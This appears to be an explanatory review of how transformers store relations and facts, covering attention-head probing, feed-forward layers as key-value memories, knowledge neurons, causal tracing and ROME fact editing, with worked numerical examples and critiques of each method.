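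In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers recognised up to 98% of opposites and 74% of synonyms in the best layer. Guessing among the five categories would give about 20%. Opposites were the easiest relation to recognise in all three models, even though such words tend to have similar vectors. The information was spread over the middle layers, with no clear peak, and was usually strongest after the whole block. In Llama, the output of the feed-forward layers was slightly more informative than that of the attention layers. In the two smaller models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, the two outputs were about equally informative.

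This counts against a simple version of the three-part reading, in which only the heads hold relations. But it does not show that feed-forward layers store relations too. Each feed-forward layer receives what the attention layers have already added to the residual stream, so it could be passing on a relation that a head had found.

A classifier can also pick up information that the model does not use. Diera and Scherp changed small sets of features inside Llama and found that the classifier's prediction often changed as expected. They did not test whether Llama's answers changed, and they limit their claims accordingly. Some of the classifiers' success also depended on word order. When the researchers reversed the pairs whose second word was more specific, and changed the labels to match, accuracy in Llama fell from 89% to 65%.

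### When heads share keys and values

In the Llama 3.1 models, several heads share one set of keys and values. Elhelo and Geva noticed that heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or one promotes the answer while another suppresses it. This makes sense because the heads in a group share W_V, so whenever they read the same word, they start from the same information about it. Each head still has its own W_Q and W_O, so they can attend to different words and write different things.

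*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) suggests that sharing keys and values also concentrates a model's abilities in fewer heads. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, whose heads all have their own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, whose heads share them. For each task, he removed heads one by one, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. For continuing repeated sequences, this took 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B and 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For questions about facts, it took 50 and 1, respectively.

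The large contrast between the two models is hard to interpret because one removal doesn't mean the same thing in both. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set of keys and values, so disabling a set affects all six. Venkatesh also used different forms of prompt and different facts for the two families, with 84 facts that all the Pythia models could recall and 230 that all the Qwen models could recall. The choice of facts can greatly affect the result. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the shared facts but only 4 on a larger set selected for that model alone. Venkatesh also points out that the two families had different training data, and that only matched models with and without shared keys and values could settle the question.

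It is also doubtful that the single head in Qwen2.5-1.5B contains the facts. The head is in the first attention layer, before any feed-forward layer has processed the prompt. Disabling one set of keys and values there reduced accuracy on facts to 1.7%. The most important head for a quite different task, working out which of two people in a sentence received something, is in the same layer. Disabling a part that every later layer depends on would produce this result even if that part held no facts. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage, but removing other heads from the first layer would have been a better comparison.

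The results for Llama 3.1 8B, which also shares keys and values, show no such bottleneck, since the model still got 22% of capitals right after losing its 19 best-matching heads. But Elhelo and Geva removed those heads only at the last position, so they would have missed a bottleneck at an earlier one.

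## How can a feed-forward layer work as a memory?

The three-part reading treats the feed-forward layers as the model's store of facts. These layers look more like a memory if you rewrite their usual equation, without changing any result, as a comparison of the input with thousands of learned patterns, each with its own learned response. People can make sense of many of these patterns and responses in trained models. They include a lot of grammar and set phrases, and a layer usually blends hundreds of responses instead of looking up one.

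### One key and one value per neuron

Leave out the constant offsets, write k_i for row i of W_1 and v_i for column i of W_2, and let N be the number of neurons. The plain feed-forward equation then becomes

FF(x) = σ(k_1 · x) v_1 + σ(k_2 · x) v_2 + … + σ(k_N · x) v_N

The vector k_i is the neuron's key and v_i is its value. The dot product measures how well the input matches the key, σ turns the match into a coefficient, and the layer adds the value multiplied by that coefficient. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's designers pointed out this interpretation in 2017.

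Attention heads also have keys and values, but a head computes them from each text, whereas a feed-forward layer's keys and values are parameters. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with names. Attention can connect the first name and surname of someone the text has just introduced, while a feed-forward layer can store the name of a celebrity from the training data.

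This example uses made-up numbers for a layer with three neurons in a model of width 3. For simplicity, the three numbers in the residual stream are the scores of "beach", "lake" and "cabin" as the next word. The input is x = (1, 2, −1), and σ is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Neuron | Key | Match (k · x) | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
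| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (3, 2, 0) | (9, 6, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 4, 6) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 2) | −1 | 0 | (1, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |

The layer adds (9, 10, 6) to the residual stream, which becomes (10, 12, 5). Neuron 1 promotes "beach" most and neuron 2 promotes "cabin" most, but their combined output promotes "lake" most, which ranks second for each neuron.

GPT-2 small has 3,072 such key-value pairs in each layer, and Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248. Since the layer's output is a sum over these pairs, an extra neuron adds one more term. *Locas* (2026) uses this to add new pairs to a model after training.

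### Why the neurons don't compete

Earlier neural networks with an explicit memory used softmax where the feed-forward layer uses σ. In the example, softmax would turn the matches 3, 2 and −1 into weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The output would be (2.18, 1.97, 0.86), which favours "beach", as the best-matching neuron does. With ReLU, every neuron that matches contributes in full, and the layer can add nothing when no key matches. Softmax allows neither, because its weights always sum to 1.

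Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, tested the resemblance between feed-forward layers and attention by removing the feed-forward layers and giving each attention head a set of learned keys and values. A single softmax covered both the learned keys and the keys from the text. On a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, such a model with 114 million parameters did as well as a transformer with 209 million. Without the learned keys and values, it did poorly. Learned key-value pairs can therefore replace feed-forward layers, although this doesn't show what the neurons of an ordinary transformer contain.

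Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, replaced ReLU with softmax in a German-to-English translation model and changed nothing else. Its BLEU score fell from 34.22 to 33.08, mainly because the softmax outputs were so small that they hardly altered the residual stream. Rescaling them brought the score back to 34.21, but with 3,072 neurons or more, ReLU was still better after rescaling. Softmax put over 85% of the weight on the top 0.2% of neurons, about six out of 3,072, so most of the layer was barely used.

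The price of letting every neuron contribute is that the layer can't retrieve one value cleanly. Zhong and colleagues estimate the noise for random keys and values. If the input is exactly the key of one neuron, its coefficient is about d, the model width. The dot product with any other key is typically about √d in size, and ReLU removes the negative half. In squared length, the noise compared with the signal is therefore about

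(N × d/2) / d² = N / (2d)

A classic layer has N = 4d neurons, so the ratio is 2 in a model of any width. The unwanted values would add up to a vector about 1.4 times as long as the wanted one. With the exponential matching that attention uses, the same calculation gives almost no noise.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that imprecise matching is an advantage because it lets unrelated pieces of knowledge share the same neurons, so a layer of fixed size can hold more. They cite an Anthropic experiment that replaced the usual activation function with one closer to softmax. The neurons became easier to interpret, but the model did worse on a test of trivia questions. This is only one comparison. Trained keys are also not random, so a real layer may separate its patterns much better than the formula implies.

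### What a gate changes

The gated equation can be split up in the same way. Neuron i then has two reading vectors, g_i (its row of W_gate) and u_i (its row of W_up):

FF(x) = sum over i of swish(g_i · x) (u_i · x) v_i

Suppose neuron 1 in the example has a gate vector of (1, 1, 0). Its gate input is then 3, and swish(3) is 2.86. If the other reading vector gives 1, the layer adds 2.86 v_1. If it gives −1, the layer subtracts the same amount, which lowers the score of "beach" by 8.6 and the score of "lake" by 5.7. A neuron in a ReLU layer can only add its value or leave it out.

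In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared the two designs with equal numbers of parameters and found that the SwiGLU model's perplexity was about 4% lower. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) states that the theoretical reasons for the success of gated layers remain poorly understood.

One possible benefit is that two reading vectors can recognise a pattern more precisely than one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied the parameters of 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A neuron's two reading vectors are usually almost perpendicular, yet they often seem to check for the same concept. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that used (1, 0) for both reading vectors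 would add its value strongly for half of all input directions. If it used (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other, it would do so only for the quarter of directions in which both coordinates are positive.

Gerstner and Schütze also compared what each neuron reads with what it writes. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons write in a direction similar to one they read (a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, ignoring the sign), and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half do. Most of these neurons strengthen a direction already present when their gate condition holds. In the last few layers, more neurons weaken what they detect. These neurons don't behave like a memory whose output is quite different from its input. Still, a similar direction can carry new information, as it might if a neuron reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". The comparison uses only the parameters, so it doesn't show how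 much the neurons affect the model's predictions.

### What the keys respond to

Any plain feed-forward layer can be written in key-value form, even one with random parameters, so evidence about what the neurons store has to come from trained models. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined a 16-layer transformer trained on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model has a width of 1,024 and uses ReLU. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, which makes 65,536 keys in total.

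The group picked 10 keys at random from each layer, 160 in total. They ran the model on every sentence in the training text and recorded each neuron's coefficient after every word. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, gives a measurement for each of the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each key, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each one as shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

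The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one of these patterns.

| Layer | Pattern that one of its keys responds to | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow |
| 6 | Military text ending with "base" or "bases" | Both |
| 10 | Something being part of a group | Semantic |
| 13 | Ends with a range of times | Semantic |
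| 16 | Television programmes | Semantic |

Shallow patterns were more common in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. A second test, which needed no human judgement, supported this. For each of 1,600 keys, the researchers deleted one word from each of the key's top 50 prefixes and measured how much the coefficient changed. Deleting the last word generally changed it more than deleting the first, but had less effect in the upper layers, where a key depends more on the text as a whole.

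The pattern for a key can be loose. Almost all of the 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5 end with "press", and a few end with "switched" or "news". Some of the "press" prefixes are about players who press a button, and others are about what someone told the press. The key evidently doesn't separate these two senses of "press", which share a row in the embedding table.

The 25 strongest prefixes are also a tiny and extreme sample. The training text has about 100 million prefixes, and Geva and colleagues found that 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons are active on a given prefix. The average neuron is therefore active on at least ten million prefixes, and the students saw 25 of them. A neuron that responds most strongly to text about television programmes may be active mostly on other kinds of text. The study also didn't compare the keys with random directions, whose strongest matches might have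 had words in common too. Its results are good evidence that the prefixes that activate a neuron most strongly share a pattern, but not that this pattern explains all of the neuron's activity.

### Which words the values favour

If a neuron stores "after this pattern, expect this word", its value should give high scores to words that follow the pattern in real text. Geva and colleagues tested this with vocabulary projection, which multiplies an internal vector by the output table to score each token. For every neuron, they checked whether the value's highest-scoring token was the next token in the training text after the prefix that most strongly activated the key.

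In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never agreed. From layer 11, the rate of agreement rose quickly, to at most 3.5%, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. That peak is about 9,000 times the 0.0004% expected from picking a token at random from the vocabulary of 267,744.

A rate can be that far above chance and still low because there are so many wrong answers. The test is also strict. Text that activates a key for television programmes might continue with hundreds of different words, and a value that favoured "episode" would fail if the strongest prefix continued with "season". But random choice is a weak standard, because some words are much more common than others. A value that always favoured "the" would be right roughly one time in twenty in ordinary English, more often than these values were. A fairer comparison would match each value with the strongest prefix of another neuron. The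 3.5% rate therefore establishes a connection between some keys and their values, but doesn't show that most neurons pair a pattern with its next word.

The connection is clearer for neurons whose values give one token a high probability. Of the 100 values that gave their top token the highest probability, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token was the actual next token after at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes, and for some it was correct after most of them. One neuron's top token is "part", which was correct for 92% of its prefixes, such as "owing in large". Another's is "line", after phrases like "ship of the" (84%), and a third's is "each", after verbs such as "resemble" (68%). These neurons seem to store set phrases and bits of grammar.

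The values in the lower layers may still hold information despite the near-zero agreement there. Vocabulary projection treats every value as if it went straight to the output table, but a value in layer 3 first passes through 13 more layers. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may represent information in a form that can't be decoded with the output table. For instance, a neuron there might help assemble a word from its pieces, as feed-forward layers in Llama 2 do, without favouring any next token.

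### How hundreds of neurons make one prediction

A feed-forward layer combines many entries at once, whereas a memory in the everyday sense returns one at a time. Geva and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 prefixes that it hadn't seen in training and found that between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer (about 400 to 2,000) were active. They then applied vocabulary projection to the output of the whole layer. In every layer, the output's highest-scoring token was not the highest-scoring token of any single neuron in at least about 68% of cases. The same was true of "lake" in the three-neuron example.

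In the exceptions, where a neuron's top prediction matched the layer's, 60% of the target words were very common ones such as "the" or "of", and 43% of the prefixes had fewer than five tokens. The researchers suggest that single neurons may store some very frequent patterns, so that the layer doesn't have to combine the outputs of several neurons.

The layers' outputs combine with the residual stream in a similar way. For about a third of prefixes, the top-ranked token in the residual stream after the first few layers was already the model's final prediction, and this share rose quickly from layer 10. A feed-forward layer usually left the stream's top token unchanged, even when the layer's own output ranked a different token first. When the top token did change, the new one was rarely the layer's own top token and was usually one that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first. Of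 100 such changes in the last layer, 34 were to a related word, such as from "gastric" to "stomach", and 66 were to an unrelated one, such as from "people" to "same".

It is risky to explain a prediction by pointing to one neuron that favours the right word, because hundreds of others also contributed. Neurons are still useful to examine. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with features that a separately trained network extracts, and finds them nearly as easy to interpret.

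### Values that promote concepts

A value vector gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, so looking only at the highest-scoring token discards most of the information. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked at the top 30 tokens. They sampled ten value vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2 small, 280 in all, and asked graduate students to find patterns shared by at least four of the 30 tokens.

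One value in GPT-2 favours "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another favours "which", "whose" and "whom". In the Wikipedia model, one favours adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly". The students could assign 55.1% of the top tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 22.7% and 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. People evidently find patterns in random lists too, which is a reason to be careful with the key patterns from 2020, but the percentages for the real values were more than twice as high. The students also found concepts in all layers, including the lower ones, where looking at only the top token had revealed almost nothing.

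The effect of a neuron on a prediction depends on two numbers. Let e_w be the output table's vector for word w and c_i the neuron's coefficient for the current text. Ignoring normalisation and later layers, the neuron multiplies the probability of w, relative to other words, by

exp(c_i × (e_w · v_i))

The dot product e_w · v_i depends only on the parameters, and the coefficient c_i is the same for all words. If the dot product is 0.5 for "coffee" and 0 for "chair", a coefficient of 3 multiplies the probability of "coffee" relative to "chair" by exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5. The neuron stores a preference for a group of words, and the text determines how strongly that preference applies.

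In 2020 the group speculated that feed-forward layers might work by vetoing the leading candidate for the next token. The 2022 results suggest instead that tokens lose the lead mainly because others overtake them. Using a larger GPT-2 with 24 layers, the researchers examined the ten most influential neurons in a layer at moments when the leading token changed. When a token took the lead and kept it, the neuron that helped it most added 8.5 to its score on average, and the one that hurt it most subtracted 4.9. When a token lost the lead, these figures were 4.0 and 3.6, and the average effect across all ten neurons was close to zero.

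This pattern did not hold in the last few layers, where some neurons strongly lowered the leading token's score. It may also be less general than it looked in 2022, because both models have ungated neurons, and a gated neuron can subtract its value as easily as add it. *More Than Memory* (2026) reports that when models retrieve information from long texts, a feed-forward layer can push the model towards the right answer or away from it, depending on the task.

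Lists of top tokens are geometric evidence, so Geva and colleagues also tested whether the values have the effect the lists suggest. They chose ten values in GPT-2 that favour words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3 for all text. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, which means the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. Ten other values, chosen with the help of a program that rates toxicity, reduced toxic continuations by only a tenth. The effect clearly depends on which values are chosen, and a neuron's top tokens can be a useful guide to what it does.

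### Phrases and procedures as well as facts

In a feed-forward layer, "memory" means a large set of additions to the residual stream, each of which depends on a learned pattern. These additions need not encode facts about the world. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes "these" when the residual stream suggests words like "nowadays" and "these" is not yet a candidate, apparently to produce the phrase "these days". Another neuron promotes "well" after "Oh", and a third promotes "there" after "here or". They chose these neurons from the last layers because they expected them to be easy to interpret, so others may be much harder to interpret. The neurons are still good examples of knowledge that a language model needs but an encyclopedia would not contain. *FFN Lens*, by Li, Cao and Liu, identifies feed-forward units that help with translation in multilingual models.

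A neuron can also carry out part of a calculation. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, a and b, and the model has to compute the larger one. A single ReLU neuron with key (1, −1) and value (0, 1) is enough. For the input (5, 3), the match is 5 − 3 = 2, so the neuron adds (0, 2) and the second number becomes 5. For (3, 5), the match is negative, so the neuron adds nothing and the second number stays 5. This neuron has a key and a value like any other, but it doesn't store a list of answers, and it works for numbers that never occurred in training.

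Trained networks can learn to do something similar. In *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer an artificial task in which the right operation depended on the input. Attention alone could not do this, and the model needed a non-linear feed-forward layer. One group of neurons handled sums and another handled maximums. Switching off either group damaged its own operation and spared the other. They also found more general neurons that direct the input to the right group. The task is far simpler than language, but they also found, in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, some neurons that specialise in nouns and others that specialise in verbs.

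Rahman and colleagues call the feed-forward layer both a key-value memory and a "dynamic computational engine". These descriptions are compatible, because the same equation describes both a neuron that completes a phrase and one that helps find a maximum. A model could also store the capital of France this way, but the equation describes any feed-forward layer, so we can't conclude from it that models store their facts there.

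## Are facts stored in the feed-forward layers?

Facts are partly stored in the feed-forward layers. In the most closely studied models, early and middle feed-forward layers supply much of the information about a person, place or company. Attention heads then pick out the fact needed to answer the prompt, and the parameters of some heads also link names with answers. The evidence comes from experiments that change a model's neurons, internal vectors or parameters and check how its output changes. The best-known experiments rewrite a fact by changing one feed-forward matrix, but a successful rewrite is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored.

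### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single neurons that express particular facts. They used a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons and gave it prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron, they raised its activation in small steps from zero to its actual value w and added up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

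score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

P′ is the rate at which P changes with the neuron's activation. If only that neuron changes, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), so the score is how much the probability would fall if the neuron's activation were set to zero.

Some high-scoring neurons might respond to the wording of a prompt rather than to the fact, so the group wrote each fact in about nine ways and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of the wordings. This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.

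Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The drop is partly to be expected, because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The model also kept about 71% of the probability on average without the neurons that supposedly express the fact.

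The group also checked which web texts activate the neurons. The two neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Our trip in Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland" (average activation 6.36) and weakly to a sentence that calls Dublin Ireland's most iconic destination (1.27). Across all facts, the average activation was 0.485 for texts containing both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 for texts containing only the subject. But the researchers hid the answer in the first group of texts and a random word in the second. A neuron that responds whenever a city's name is missing could produce much of this difference without storing anything about Ireland.

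Finally, they tried to change facts by editing the neurons' value vectors. They subtracted the old answer's embedding row from each vector and added eight times the new answer's row. This changed the model's top answer in 48.5% of cases and made it the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons never produced the intended answer. Erasing a whole type of fact worked better. Setting the value vectors of 20 birthplace neurons to zero doubled the model's perplexity on birthplaces and raised it by only 1% on other relations. These neurons clearly matter for the facts in question, but editing four of them usually isn't enough to replace one fact with another.

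### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched by layer and position instead of by neuron. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
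2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embedding rows for the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector at one layer and position.

The effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last position of the prompt.

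In a further test, Meng and colleagues kept the outputs of later feed-forward layers at the subject's last token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in a low layer then had little effect, so the vector must normally affect the model's output through those feed-forward layers. Fixing the attention outputs instead did not have a similar effect. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, which attention later copies to the last position.

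Another explanation fits these results almost as well. The noise makes the subject's name unrecognisable, and early feed-forward layers help to assemble names from their tokens. Restoring their outputs at the last token of "Space Needle" might therefore let the model identify the building, while the fact that it is in Seattle comes from elsewhere. Causal tracing shows that these layers are important for getting from the name to the answer, but it can't distinguish recognising a subject from recalling something about it.

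### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test their account, Meng and colleagues tried to write a new fact into a single feed-forward layer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only W_2, the matrix that turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. Here "key" means the whole list of activations, k*, that the layer's neurons have at the last token of "Space Needle", rather than the incoming weights of one neuron, as it did earlier. The researchers compute k* by averaging these activations over 50 short random texts placed before the name.

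They then search for an output vector, v*, that would make the model continue with "Paris". The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the building doesn't become something else entirely. The last step is to change W_2 so that it turns k* into v*:

W_2′ = W_2 + (v* − W_2 k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*) · k*)

The first bracket is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. C records which patterns of activation are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and using its inverse reduces the update's effect on them. The update is called rank-one because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector.

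In a small example, suppose W_2 is a 2 × 2 matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The key is (2, 1), and the layer should output (2, 6) for it instead of (2, 1). Suppose also that activations in the first direction are more common, with C equal to 4 in that direction and 1 in the other. Then C⁻¹k* = (0.5, 1), its dot product with k* is 2, and the update is

(0, 5)ᵀ (0.5, 1) / 2 = a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1.25, 2.5)

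The new matrix turns (2, 1) into (2, 6), as intended. It also turns (1, 0) into (1, 1.25), an unwanted side effect. Without C, the result would have been (1, 2), so C reduces the damage to the more common direction but does not remove it. In GPT-2 XL, W_2 has over ten million entries and ROME can change nearly all of them slightly, so the edit is confined to one layer but not to a few neurons.

The researchers search for a v* that produces the new answer, so the edited prompt should produce it. It is more informative to test whether the new fact holds in other wordings and whether other facts survive. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, to test both. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, but for neighbouring subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, the old answer should stay more probable.

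| Model and method | Edited prompt | Other wordings | Neighbours unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Same, with small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

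ROME was the only one of these methods that did well on all three tests. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, while its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, didn't change. The scoring is somewhat lenient, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability was on average 98 percentage points higher than the old one's on the edited prompt, but only 63 points higher with other wordings.

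The edits generalised best when the researchers made them at the subject's last token in middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effects. They took the match as confirmation that facts are stored there.

### A good place to edit need not be where the fact was

The match holds for averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether it also holds for individual facts. If it does, and causal tracing finds one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second. The researchers traced 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly and edited each one at nine of the model's 28 layers.

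"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) found that editing a layer did not work better for facts with a stronger traced effect there. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the traced effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the traced effect raised this only to 94.8%. Causal tracing located many facts mainly in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that the standard methods edit, yet those methods still edited them successfully.

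One weakness of this result is that edit success varied little. ROME reached at least 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. If almost every edit works, tracing can't do much to predict which ones will. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because the result was the same when they measured success with other wordings or neighbouring subjects, used GPT-2 XL, or used other editing methods. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where you might expect the original location to matter more. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the layer alone.

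Their proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". If so, a new fact in one layer can override the old one, which may still be in the parameters.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows which vectors carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the parameters can alter the model's answer. They don't conclude that tracing is useless, and it did correctly point to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The distinction is a reasonable defence of tracing, but it removes much of the support that ROME seemed to give to the idea that facts are stored in the middle feed-forward layers. ROME shows that such a layer can store a fact, but not that training put one there.

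Later work with ROME fits this more modest interpretation. *CounterMoral* (2026) edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B at a software library's default layer, without causal tracing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a recurrent model that isn't a transformer. This is possible because ROME's equation works for any matrix that turns one vector into another, not just those in feed-forward layers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the change to identify the edited layer. Training may store a fact quite differently from an edit that leaves such a mark.

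### Grammar, reversals and synonyms

A different objection concerns what the edited layers store. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar, using sentences in which BERT must choose between the singular "this" or "that" and the plural "these" or "those". The method found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural. It identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that".

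Switching off the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to use other plural words, such as "both" and "several". It had a similar effect on "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often comes before one. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The effect on BERT's choices was small. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on one set of sentences and by less on three others.

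In these results, the same method finds neurons for grammar and for facts, in the same upper layers. A neuron's high score for "The capital of Ireland is ___" therefore doesn't guarantee that it holds a fact, since the method would also pick out a neuron that handles the form of the sentence. The results don't show that the same neurons handle both grammar and facts. Nor are they evidence against the storage of facts in feed-forward layers, which could easily hold grammar as well.

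Niu and colleagues' second argument is harder to answer. They say that someone who knows that Rome is Canada's capital should also know that Canada is the country whose capital is Rome. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, the model continued "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". When they edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They also cite Yao and colleagues, who tested whether edits carry over to their consequences. For example, if an edit moves someone's education from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that the person studied in Boston instead of Dublin. Edits carried over to such consequences about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for simple rewordings.

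The first two failures are unsurprising given the ROME equation. The new matrix gives a different output only for activations that resemble k*, which the researchers measured at the last token of "Canada" or "toothache". In "Rome is the capital of", the subject is "Rome", whose activations are different. Meng and colleagues had already pointed out that the two directions need separate edits. Ordinary training has the same limitation, known as the reversal curse. Models that learn "A is B" often can't produce "B is A". So an edit that works in only one direction may closely match how these models store facts.

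The failure with synonyms is more informative. If the early layers turned "toothache" and "tooth pain" into nearly the same vector, an edit in the middle layers should affect both. Instead, the edit seems to attach the new answer to one name and not to the idea behind it. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". A one-way link from "Canada" to "Ottawa" is still information about the world, and the parameters must hold it somewhere, but it is much less than people mean by knowing a fact.

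### Neurons that direct rather than store

Balogh (2026) argues in *Darkness Visible* that the supposed knowledge neurons don't hold facts. He examined the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small and identified 27 of its 3,072 neurons that seem to control how much the layer changes a prediction. Some push the prediction towards common words such as "the", and others suppress unlikely candidates. He then used Dai and colleagues' scoring method on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt were among these 27, whereas random choice would give about 0.2. Eight of the 27 scored that highly on at least 16 of the 20 prompts, but if neurons stored separate facts, a prompt about Paris should have different high-scoring neurons from one about Jupiter.

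Switching off the 20 highest-scoring neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. If these neurons stored the answer, you'd expect the probability to fall. The rise is also strange given how the neurons were chosen, since a high positive score means that switching off that neuron alone lowers the probability. The neurons may behave differently together, or some of the scores may have been large and negative.

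Balogh also tested whether the layer's remaining neurons could together produce the answer. They ranked the right token in the top ten for 18 of 160 prompts, mostly where the wording leaves few options, as in "300,000 km per" followed by "second". For the capital of France, they ranked "Paris" 6,092nd, while the whole model ranked it fifth, so the fact must have come from earlier in the model.

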